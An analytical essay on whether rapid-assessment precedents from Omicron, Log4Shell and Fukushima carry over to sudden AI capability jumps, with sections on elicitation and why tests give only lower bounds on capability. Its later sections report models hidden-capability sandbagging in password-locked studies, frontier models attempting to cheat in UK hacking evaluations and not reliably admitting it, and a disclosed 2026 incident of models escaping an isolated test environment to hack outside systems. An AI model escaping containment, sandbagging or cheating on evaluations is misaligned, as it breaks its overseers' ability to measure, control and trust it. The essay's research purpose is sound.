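# Where rapid-assessment precedents from pathogens, software flaws and accidents fail for AI capability jumps

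## What a rapid assessment is and what an AI capability jump would ask of it

A rapid assessment is a judgement, made within days to guide action, of what a new threat is, what it can do and how bad it may be. Health agencies make such judgements about new variants of a virus, security teams about newly found software flaws, and nuclear regulators about accidents at power stations. Researchers and policy institutes have begun to ask whether governments could do the same for artificial intelligence if an AI system turned out to have a dangerous capability that nobody had prepared for. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, fields in which experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. The Institute for Law & AI expects that in an AI-related national security crisis the US government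 would have to find and mobilise outside specialists within days or weeks.

In those first days, the people in charge need at least rough answers to five questions: what is it, what can it do, who is exposed, how bad could it be, and what should people do about it now? They rarely get all the answers at once. An assessment can be useful while severity is still a guess, as long as its advice on what to do now doesn't depend on that guess.

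### Omicron, Log4Shell and Fukushima in their first days

Omicron was a variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. In mid-November 2021, cases were climbing in Gauteng, the South African province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria, and a common PCR test was failing to detect one of its target genes in more and more samples. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes what followed. Laboratories sequenced eight of these samples and found on 19 November that all eight belonged to a new lineage. Further sequencing found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from around the province, and on 23 November scientists in Botswana put four matching genomes on GISAID, a database for sharing virus genomes. South Africa reported the variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November. An advisory group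 met on 26 November, and WHO named Omicron a variant of concern the same day. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) cited the large number of mutations, preliminary signs of more reinfection, and a faster rise than in earlier surges. It asked countries to sequence more, share genomes and report their first cases. On 28 November, WHO said in *Update on Omicron* (2021) that it did not yet know whether Omicron spread more easily or caused worse disease, and that understanding its severity would take "days to several weeks". By 16 December, 87 countries had detected the variant.

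Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, free software that Java programs use to keep a log of their activity. Developers have built Log4j into thousands of other packages. An attacker who could get a crafted message into the log could run their own code on the machine. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, with a proof of concept, to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. Apache had written a fix but not yet released it when, on 9 December, a Chinese security firm posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit on WeChat. On 10 December Apache released the repaired version and published the flaw's identifier, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, put out a statement. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database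 gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0, because the attack was simple and needed no privileges or user action. Five days after disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Nobody had a list of who used Log4j, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Researchers found four more flaws in Log4j before the end of December. Seven months later the Board concluded, with some surprise, that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted.

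The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 Accident Timeline* records that Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant shut down in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and lost its external power supply a minute later. The tsunami then wrecked much of the plant's safety equipment, and three operating reactors lost their cooling. By the following afternoon, the authorities had evacuated a 3 km zone around the plant and were extending the evacuation to 10 km. They ordered everyone within 20 km to leave at 18:25 on 12 March, about three hours after the operator reported an explosion at Unit 1, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) shows that Japan rated the event that day at Level 4 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7. On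 18 March the authorities rated each of the three reactors at Level 5. The agency confirmed that on 12 April they treated the three as a single event and provisionally rated it at Level 7, having estimated that the plant had released about a tenth as much radioactive material into the air as Chernobyl.

The three assessments each lacked different information. WHO had Omicron's genome and could identify the variant, but knew little about how ill it would make people. Log4Shell quickly received a severity score, but organisations had to search their own systems to find out whether they were exposed. In Japan, officials could mark the exposed area as a circle on a map, but the official rating stayed below its final level for a month. The evacuation still went ahead without waiting for the rating, and WHO's requests made sense whether Omicron proved mild or severe. But early action can be disruptive,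 and a wrong decision does harm whether it leads to too much action or too little. An estimated 170,000 people had to leave the 20 km zone around Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA later estimated that radiation doses to the public had been low, though it could not say with much confidence what children had taken in during the first days.

### Capability, and what counts as a jump

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Its capability is what it can do when someone tries competently to get it to, and that condition accounts for most of the difficulty in assessing it.

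Suppose a tester pastes part of a program into a chat window and asks a model to find a security flaw. The model returns generic advice. The tester then builds a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With the scaffold, the model can read the whole program, run it, see what failed and try again up to 200 times. On attempt 140, it produces a working attack. The weights are the same in both tests, so by the definition above, the model had the capability from the start, but the chat test didn't reveal it.

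Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. An elicitation set-up is a particular combination of prompt, scaffold, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen kind of task). The imaginary tester used two set-ups and got two very different answers. Tests of a model's ability to break into networks often take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can measure an attacker's skill without harming anyone, as some of the government tests of 2026 did. A latent ability is one that the model's weights can support but that no test or user has yet brought out.

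Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do, as distinct from what it can do. If the developer trains the model in the example to refuse requests for attack code, the capability remains available to the developer's staff, to anyone who steals the weights and switches the filters off, and to anyone who finds a wording that gets past the refusal. Two of the three scenarios that Wasil and colleagues work through depend on this difference. In one, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the other, users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

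An AI capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than those responsible for responding had planned for. For example, if a cybersecurity agency's plans assume that models will be able to write attack code in two years, and a model can do so this month, that is a jump, even if researchers who follow the trend expected it. A steep rise is not a jump if the agency had already planned for it. A better scaffold around an existing model could also cause a jump.

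In Wasil and colleagues' remaining scenario, a company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, and by preliminary estimates research speeds up tenfold. Some employees are worried about national security but do not know whom in government to tell. Officials have heard of the idea of runaway AI progress but rank it below their other concerns. The scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence that events will go this way, but it shows how far plans could fall behind the technology and how a government could miss a jump for ordinary reasons like these.

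### What the assessor has to work with

How much an assessor can learn in a few days depends heavily on what the developer provides. With the weights and enough hardware, an assessor can do most of what the developer can, including fine-tuning the model, training away its refusals and trying different elicitation set-ups. If the model is available only as a service, the assessor can send requests and read the replies, often with the safeguards running. When the model fails a task, it may be hard to tell whether it could not do it or would not. Sometimes the assessor has only a company's report, and can ask how hard the testers tried and whether the figures are consistent, but cannot rerun the test.

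The precedents differ widely on this point. Omicron's genomes were in a shared database before WHO classified the variant, and Log4j is open source, so any competent programmer could inspect the faulty code. Fukushima is closer to the company report. The operator told the Japanese regulator what was happening inside the plant, the regulator told the IAEA, and the IAEA later admitted that communication with its official contact point in Japan had been difficult early on. Communication improved after the Director General flew to Japan and the agency stationed liaison officers in Tokyo.

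The starting position for AI looks no better. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies, and that the voluntary arrangements under which they share information with the US government already face hurdles and will probably prove inadequate as the companies come to have more to lose by being open. The Institute for Law & AI examined whether the government could bring in experts once a crisis had started. It found that even the expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. One of the more promising routes excludes for-profit companies, which rules out the firms where much of the expertise is. Both organisations argue for more government capacity, so we should expect them to paint a gloomy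 picture, but the hiring times are hard to dispute. A judgement needed within days will come from people already in post or from the developer's own staff, who have a stake in the answer.

To close this gap, Wasil and colleagues propose that the government regularly interview employees of AI developers, place auditors inside the companies, and staff a hotline with people who can recognise an AI emergency from a caller's description. CNAS proposes that officials prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. These measures all have to be in place beforehand, as genome sequencing was in southern Africa.

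### A model, an incident and a product

"AI emergency" can refer to three things that need different kinds of assessment. The first is a new model, where the question is what anybody could do with it. The second is an incident, something a model did or helped a person do. The third is a product, something a model has produced that exists apart from the model, such as a newly found software flaw or a pathogen design.

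A model's products are the easiest to fit to the precedents. If a model finds another flaw like Log4Shell, it is still a flaw in a program, so analysts can score it in the usual way and system owners still have to search their own machines for it. But analysts would have to assess the model itself to learn whether it could find a thousand more flaws by the end of the month, because the score covers only the one it found.

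An incident leaves traces, so investigators can read logs, count the machines affected and establish a sequence of events, much as they did at Fukushima. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS calls the first publicly known incident of AI models escaping an isolated testing environment. The models reached the internet without authorisation and hacked into outside systems. Assessing the incident means finding out what they affected. The incident also proves that the models could do at least that much, but finding out how much more they could have done, with other instructions or more time, again requires assessing the models themselves. Some incidents involve no capability jump. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, imagines a defence system that misclassifies something and sets off an accidental military escalation, which would be a failure of competence.

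So the hard case is assessing the model itself, before it has done any harm or while the harm is still small. Each of the precedents had enabling conditions, features of the case that let assessors reach a usable judgement in days. Four differences between an AI model and a virus, a software flaw or a reactor may remove those conditions. First, tests of an AI system give only a lower bound on its capability, not an upper bound. Second, abilities can surface after the assessment is finished, when someone finds a better way to use the same weights. Third, assessors have no physical model from which to compute what an AI system can do. Fourth, AI has no agreed severity scale, meaning a published rule that turns facts about a threat into a level or score that different bodies read in the same way.

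## When a difference defeats a precedent

Four differences between AI and the precedents don't by themselves make the precedents useless, because any two cases differ in countless ways, most of which don't matter. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts how judges extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse, but not to a case in which a defective crane had injured a workman. A crane looks far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does. But the precedent didn't apply to the crane because the original ruling depended on the consumer having no chance to examine the product first, and the workman could examine the crane and knew it was defective.

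### Which differences count

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about another case, the target. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Mary Hesse supplied much of the vocabulary for comparing the two. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, explains it with Hesse's example of somebody wondering whether there are humans on the Moon. Known similarities, such as the Earth and the Moon both being spherical, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever holds for the source but remains an open question for the target, here the presence of humans.

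Hesse required an acceptable analogical argument to include observable similarities, to rest on causal relations within the source, and to involve no known difference between source and target in the source's essential properties. The third condition is a problem because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. The Moon's lack of an atmosphere defeats the argument that it has humans as the Earth does, since they would have nothing to breathe, but it doesn't affect the argument that the Moon casts a round shadow as the Earth does, which depends only on shape.

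Paul Bartha's own test deals with this by starting from the conclusion. Whoever makes the argument must first explain how the shared features are connected to the conclusion in the source. There must then be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and the target must not lack any feature the connection depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the analogy, a mathematician would check whether the proof for rectangles relies on anything that has no counterpart in three dimensions.

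Counting similarities or differences does not show whether a precedent applies, because some of them may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that congruent line segments do too.

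How strong an analogy has to be also depends on what people will do with it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal rods attracted electricity, and he suggested that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal connection between this property and the other twelve. The analogy was a good enough reason to run the experiment, but it would have been a poor reason to tell people that their houses were safe. Rapid assessments often have to support that kind of safety advice.

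The philosopher John Norton doubts that any formal scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, whether an analogy holds depends on particular facts about the target. If he is right, a test like Bartha's is a checklist, and only facts about models and how people test them can settle the argument over AI.

### One event, many classes

Choosing the source case is difficult because any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It obviously affects anyone who defines probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it.

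Suppose an official learns that an AI model can now break into well-defended networks, and wants to know whether the first estimates of severity are likely to be too high or too low. If the event belongs with software flaws, Log4Shell suggests they will be too high, since attackers exploited it less than many experts had predicted. If it belongs with industrial accidents, Fukushima suggests the opposite, because its official severity rating kept rising. If it belongs with new variants, the official should perhaps copy WHO, which declined to judge Omicron's severity in the first days. The official couldn't work out which precedent to follow by getting better data on the three.

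Larger comparisons have the same problem. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier waves of computing. The nuclear comparison leads him to expect a small chance of irreversible catastrophe. The industrial one suggests long-run growth with painful shocks on the way, and the computing one suggests falling costs and a few dominant producers. He regards the three views as complementary, which is reasonable for a broad picture, but an official with one decision to make this week must choose which expectation to act on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can make this choice less of a problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot settle it for an individual case.

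It is more useful to ask which facts each recommendation depends on than to ask what AI is like. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) does this for international rules. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, a governance structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the Internet's model may be enough. AI that is both accessible and very risky might call for something closer to the governance of genetic engineering. If a dangerous model turned out to run on an ordinary laptop, the case for the nuclear model would no longer hold.

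### The argument in four steps

For rapid assessment, the facts to look for are the enabling conditions. The case against carrying a lesson over to AI goes as follows:

1. Fast assessment in the precedents relied on an enabling condition.
2. AI lacks that condition.
3. The lesson in question needs the condition.
4. So the lesson does not transfer to AI.

Each of the four differences corresponds to one condition. The first condition is a limit on what the threat can do. A reactor, for example, cannot release more radioactive material than it holds. Another is that the object stays the same while people study it, as a published version of Log4j does. Assessors also had causal models, such as the physics that connects a radioactive release to the dose downwind. Analysts of catastrophic AI risk have few comparable models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most of their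 work remains qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting risk thresholds.

The last condition is a shared scale. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* points out that the IAEA's standard incident classes let different bodies interpret an event without renegotiating what words mean during a crisis. It adds that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries that such classes need.

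These four conditions concern how people reach a judgement within days, and other lessons from history may depend on other conditions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing opinions about AI risk, traces one disagreement to whether the historical pattern of technological countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance. Even a perfect assessment would not settle that question.

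One way to defend a precedent is to show that it also lacked the condition AI is said to lack. Some critics of the nuclear comparison claim that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI has none. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* answers that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments and others had to negotiate it. If so, nuclear governance developed without a hard line, and the lack of one can't by itself rule out a similar approach to AI.

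Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* is open to the same reply, since it treats the difficulty of judging a rival's progress as a limit of the nuclear analogy. But one of its examples is the shock over Sputnik in 1957, so governments in the nuclear age had this difficulty too.

The objector can also say that AI has a substitute for the missing condition, because people can write a severity scale even if none has been agreed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a single five-level scale for 24 categories of risk. The researchers concede that a scale this broad is unavoidably imprecise, and that people may find its thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. That suggests a scale for cyberattacks alone might work better, but it would be a substitute only if different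 bodies agreed to use it.

The remaining reply is that the lesson works without the condition. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. He takes the idea of committing beforehand from older fields, but argues that AI can't wait for agreement about the threats or for a long record of incidents. An operator can file such a plan without a common severity scale as long as it describes its trigger concretely. A plan that promises only to act in "a severe incident" would still need a shared scale.

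### Two lessons and one missing limit

If tests of an AI model can't establish an upper bound on its capability, that limitation affects two lessons from the precedents very differently.

"Share the specimen at once" is a lesson from Omicron. The genomes from Botswana were useful before anyone could judge Omicron's severity, because any laboratory with sequencing equipment could compare its own samples with them and recognise the variant. This reason doesn't depend on a limit to how bad Omicron could be, so the argument against the lesson fails at its third step and the lesson still holds.

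The AI equivalent would be for a developer to let outside assessors test a model as soon as its own staff see something alarming. The assessors could try elicitation set-ups the developer hadn't thought of, like the scaffold that succeeded on attempt 140. Without an upper bound on the model's capabilities, the developer has more reason to share access, because each competent new attempt may raise the lower bound.

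The lesson still needs some adjustment, because anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model, whereas a genome file can't infect the person who downloads it. This difference affects how widely a developer should share a model, but not whether outsiders should see it early. Instead of using a public database, the developer would have to give access only to assessors whom it or a government has vetted.

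The lesson "declare the area outside the computed limit safe" comes from reactor accidents, and it does not transfer to AI because we have no such limit for AI models. In principle, engineers can start with the amount of radioactive material in a plant, calculate how far a dangerous dose could travel in bad weather, and tell people beyond that distance to stay at home. Now suppose that a model breaks into poorly defended networks on a cyber range but fails against well-defended ones, and an agency announces that banks with good defences needn't act. To justify the announcement, the agency would have to know that the model would fail under every elicitation set-up an attacker might use, but it knows only that the model failed under the set-ups its testers tried.

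A fair objection is that Fukushima had no reliable limit in the early hours either. Officials widened the evacuation zone twice in little more than a day. An agency could draw a different lesson from this and apply it to AI by marking a provisional boundary, moving it outwards as news comes in, and not calling the other side safe.

The objector might also propose a substitute limit based on access, arguing that other people are safe from a model, whatever it can do, if only the developer has it and runs it in isolation from outside networks. But this limit protects people only while the isolation holds, and isolation failed in the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. It's hard to see how anyone could do without a limit altogether, because calling an area safe means claiming that the threat can't reach it.

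### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Much of the writing on AI analogies doesn't include this kind of check. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has sorted 55 such analogies into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). The nuclear analogy has had the most thorough review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Critics often dismiss such lessons because AI is a general-purpose technology, consists of software that is hard to monitor, and has produced nothing like the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the analogy don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for failures to avoid, and cite radical proposals from the 1940s to get their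 own taken seriously.

The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will resist a deal that locks in one country's lead. This lesson applies even though software is unlike uranium, because it depends on rivalry between states, which is present in both cases.

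Copying an institution causes more trouble. Many works propose an "IAEA for AI", but Hatz found that most analyses stress the limits of the IAEA model, including how much harder it is to monitor fast-changing software than nuclear material. Research on controlling advanced chips treats them as a counterpart to uranium, but is more careful about the comparison. It acknowledges that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. It keeps the reasoning about controlling a scarce input without assuming that nuclear detection methods will work.

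Hatz's favourable verdict deserves somewhat less weight than it first appears to. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which probably tilts the sample towards people who find the comparison useful. The fact that statesmen once took a bold proposal seriously is also no evidence that it would work. Hatz herself reports the warning that there is only one nuclear history to learn from, so we can't see how other choices would have turned out.

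*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) shows how convenience can decide the choice of precedent. The paper relies on nuclear arms control partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence. It sets aside chemical weapons treaties and other comparisons to avoid fragmenting its argument. It explains these choices openly, and they may make the argument easier to communicate. But familiarity is no reason to expect a lesson to transfer, and readers who see only one comparison can't tell whether another would have led to a different conclusion.

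Some critics make the opposite mistake and reject the whole analogy because of a few large differences. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the differences outweigh the similarities because tens of firms and countries are developing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. These are good objections to a plan for keeping AI in the hands of a few states, but they have no bearing on whether a company should report an accident promptly.

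In some comparisons, nobody can yet tell whether a difference matters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) likens AI developers to the organisations behind the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where people gradually came to accept departures from safe practice. AI has a recognised field of safety research, and the major developers employ substantial safety teams, so the comparison might be unfair. The paper argues that awareness of a risk isn't enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, but acknowledges that this is hard to verify because the full evidence appears only after a disaster.

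## Why tests of an AI system give only lower bounds

If the imaginary tester had stopped after the chat test, or after attempt 139 with the scaffold, they would have wrongly reported that the model couldn't write the attack.

A little notation shows why this can happen in any test. Let *E* be all the elicitation set-ups that a competent person could use on a model, and let *s*(*e*) be the model's true score on some task under set-up *e*. Capability is the best of these scores:

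*C*(*E*) = max { *s*(*e*) : *e* ∈ *E* }

Nobody can try everything in *E*. A tester tries a subset, *T*, and learns the best score within it:

*C*(*T*) = max { *s*(*e*) : *e* ∈ *T* } ≤ *C*(*E*), because *T* ⊆ *E*

Adding a set-up to *T* can raise *C*(*T*) or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. One genuine success therefore proves the ability, even if later tests fail. If every set-up in *T* fails, one outside *T* might still succeed. *T* may contain the best set-up, in which case *C*(*T*) equals the highest capability any set-up would show, but the tester can't tell this from the scores.

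Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also argue, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

The argument needs some limit on *E*, because any model can pass a test if the prompt contains the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary supplies the ability the test is meant to measure. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because enough of it will teach a model things it couldn't do before. But the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker,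 so *E* should include any cheap training that makes a model dangerous.

Whether to measure a system's best or average performance depends on the purpose of the test. A firm buying a coding assistant should care about how well it usually does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding a system's limits requires measuring its best-case performance, including what it can do after a person helps it past an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. Best-case performance is the right measure for misuse, because an attacker can discard failed attempts.

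### No success in ten attempts

Even within a single set-up, a few attempts provide little evidence of how often a model succeeds. If the model succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 26%. A tester who has seen ten failures can say, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is no higher than 26%. Lowering that limit to 3% would take 99 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

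Now suppose the true rate is 3%. The model will fail all ten of the tester's attempts about 74% of the time, so it will probably look harmless to the tester. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a model lacks knowledge that the task requires, all 100 attempts will fail for the same reason. An average success rate of 3% over many tasks could also mean that the model always solves three tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, so repetition wouldn't help. Repetition is also practical only when failed attempts have little consequence. Someone with a copy of the target program can make 100 attempts at home and keep the one that crashes it, whereas someone probing a bank's live network may set off an alarm on the second attempt.

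The 26% also applies only to the set-up the tester used, so ten failures in a chat window put no limit on the success rate with a debugger.

### How much more a better set-up can find

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Its developers concluded that language models were still far from doing this well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Each prompt contained a program's entire source code, and the model had to answer without any reasoning. Human researchers don't work that way, so Glazunov and Brand built Naptime, a scaffold that gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt.

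One group of tests involved buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a section of memory than that section can hold. The model had to use the overflow to make the program print a result it could never print in normal use. GPT-4 Turbo had averaged 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's tests. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on the first attempt and 1.00 when Glazunov and Brand counted the best of ten attempts.

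They also ran Meta's original prompt 20 times, and GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20. Every success with that prompt was partial, and they expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however many times anyone repeated it. A tester who responded to the low score by only repeating the same test would never have discovered what the model could do.

Small changes to the prompt mattered too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 over 20 attempts with Naptime, and 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Naptime barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 with it and 0.19 with the old prompt over 20 attempts, though they suspected that this model needed the same extra sentence. The test programs were artificial, and each contained a flaw. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could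 make much difference to a security researcher's daily work.

Models have changed a great deal since then, and many now come with good tools and long memories, so some of the easy gains may be gone. The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five difficult benchmarks. They kept the scaffold simple and mainly varied how long a model could work. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and allowed up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was right.

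Larger budgets helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
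| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains are evidence against the idea that every published score is far below what the model could achieve. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already generous. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger produced almost no gain, but allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate by 14 points. A score that has stopped rising with the token budget may still rise when the tester changes something else.

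That 14-point gain counts the best answer in each run, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. This overstates the gain for medicine, where a patient can't tell which answer was best. It is a fairer measure for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results from 71 hacking exercises, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. All ten models were still improving when the budget ran out.

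Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a fixed, modest budget will therefore tend to underestimate the newest model most, which makes a capability jump harder to recognise.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved models by the same amount as five to twenty times more training computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR found much larger differences between elicitation methods than between versions of a model on certain tasks where models act over many steps. It concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up is only a claim about a test configuration. The low scores for GPT-4 Turbo, for example, were accurate for the configuration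 that produced them.

Later testers may get better results from a model because they have learned how to use it, try harder, or get lucky. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) proposes to exploit all three by having teams compete to get the most out of AI on a task, and describes two such hacking contests. A government could commission a contest like this in a crisis, but the winning score would still be a lower bound on what the AI can do.

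### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the true value of *C*(*E*) for an ordinary model, so nobody can say how far a test fell short of it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Then they tried to recover the full performance without the password and measured how close they came.

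Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as a piece of code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example carries less information. Training on one easily recognised kind of problem also improved performance on other kinds. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) later also used password-locked models to compare methods of recovering hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that had learned to underperform, whereas prompting was unreliable.

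The method had limits even in these favourable conditions. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model on poor examples, they recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many examples they used. When they had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) recovered most of the performance, provided the model was first trained on at least decent examples. In one task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, even fine-tuning on good examples never recovered all of the hidden performance.

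The experiments also relied on training examples that assessors of a new model may lack. The models with hidden abilities were fairly small, and the researchers could train them on answers from GPT-4 or on reference solutions. When a new model is better than anyone who could write such examples, assessors have nothing suitable to train it on.

### Scores that are too high

So far the errors have all led testers to underestimate what the model can do. But the inequality *C*(*T*) ≤ *C*(*E*) holds for true scores, and testers only have measured scores. If a measured score is too high, it may not be a lower bound.

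A faulty test can also overestimate a model, and the Naptime paper, though famous for showing that models had been underestimated, contains an example. In a second group of CyberSecEval 2 tests, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs contained a check that stopped them whenever they met an unexpected character, so a model could cause a crash just by typing one. When they removed the check and ran the tests again, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

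A model may also have seen the answers, or something close to them, before the test, and some models look for the answers during it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* warns that the tasks developers use in training increasingly resemble benchmarks, so strong benchmark performance may not carry over to unfamiliar work.

In July 2026, AISI published a study of this behaviour, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking in a simulated environment, within set limits. AISI used another language model to search the records of each run for cheating, after checking that model against examples people had identified. All five models tested attempted to cheat. Constantin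 (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and they are lower bounds too, because the monitor may have missed some cases. They don't mean that a tenth of AISI's published successes are false. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability result, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its reported results. But the reviewers may also have missed some cases. Asking the models wouldn't reliably reveal these, because the models didn't reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

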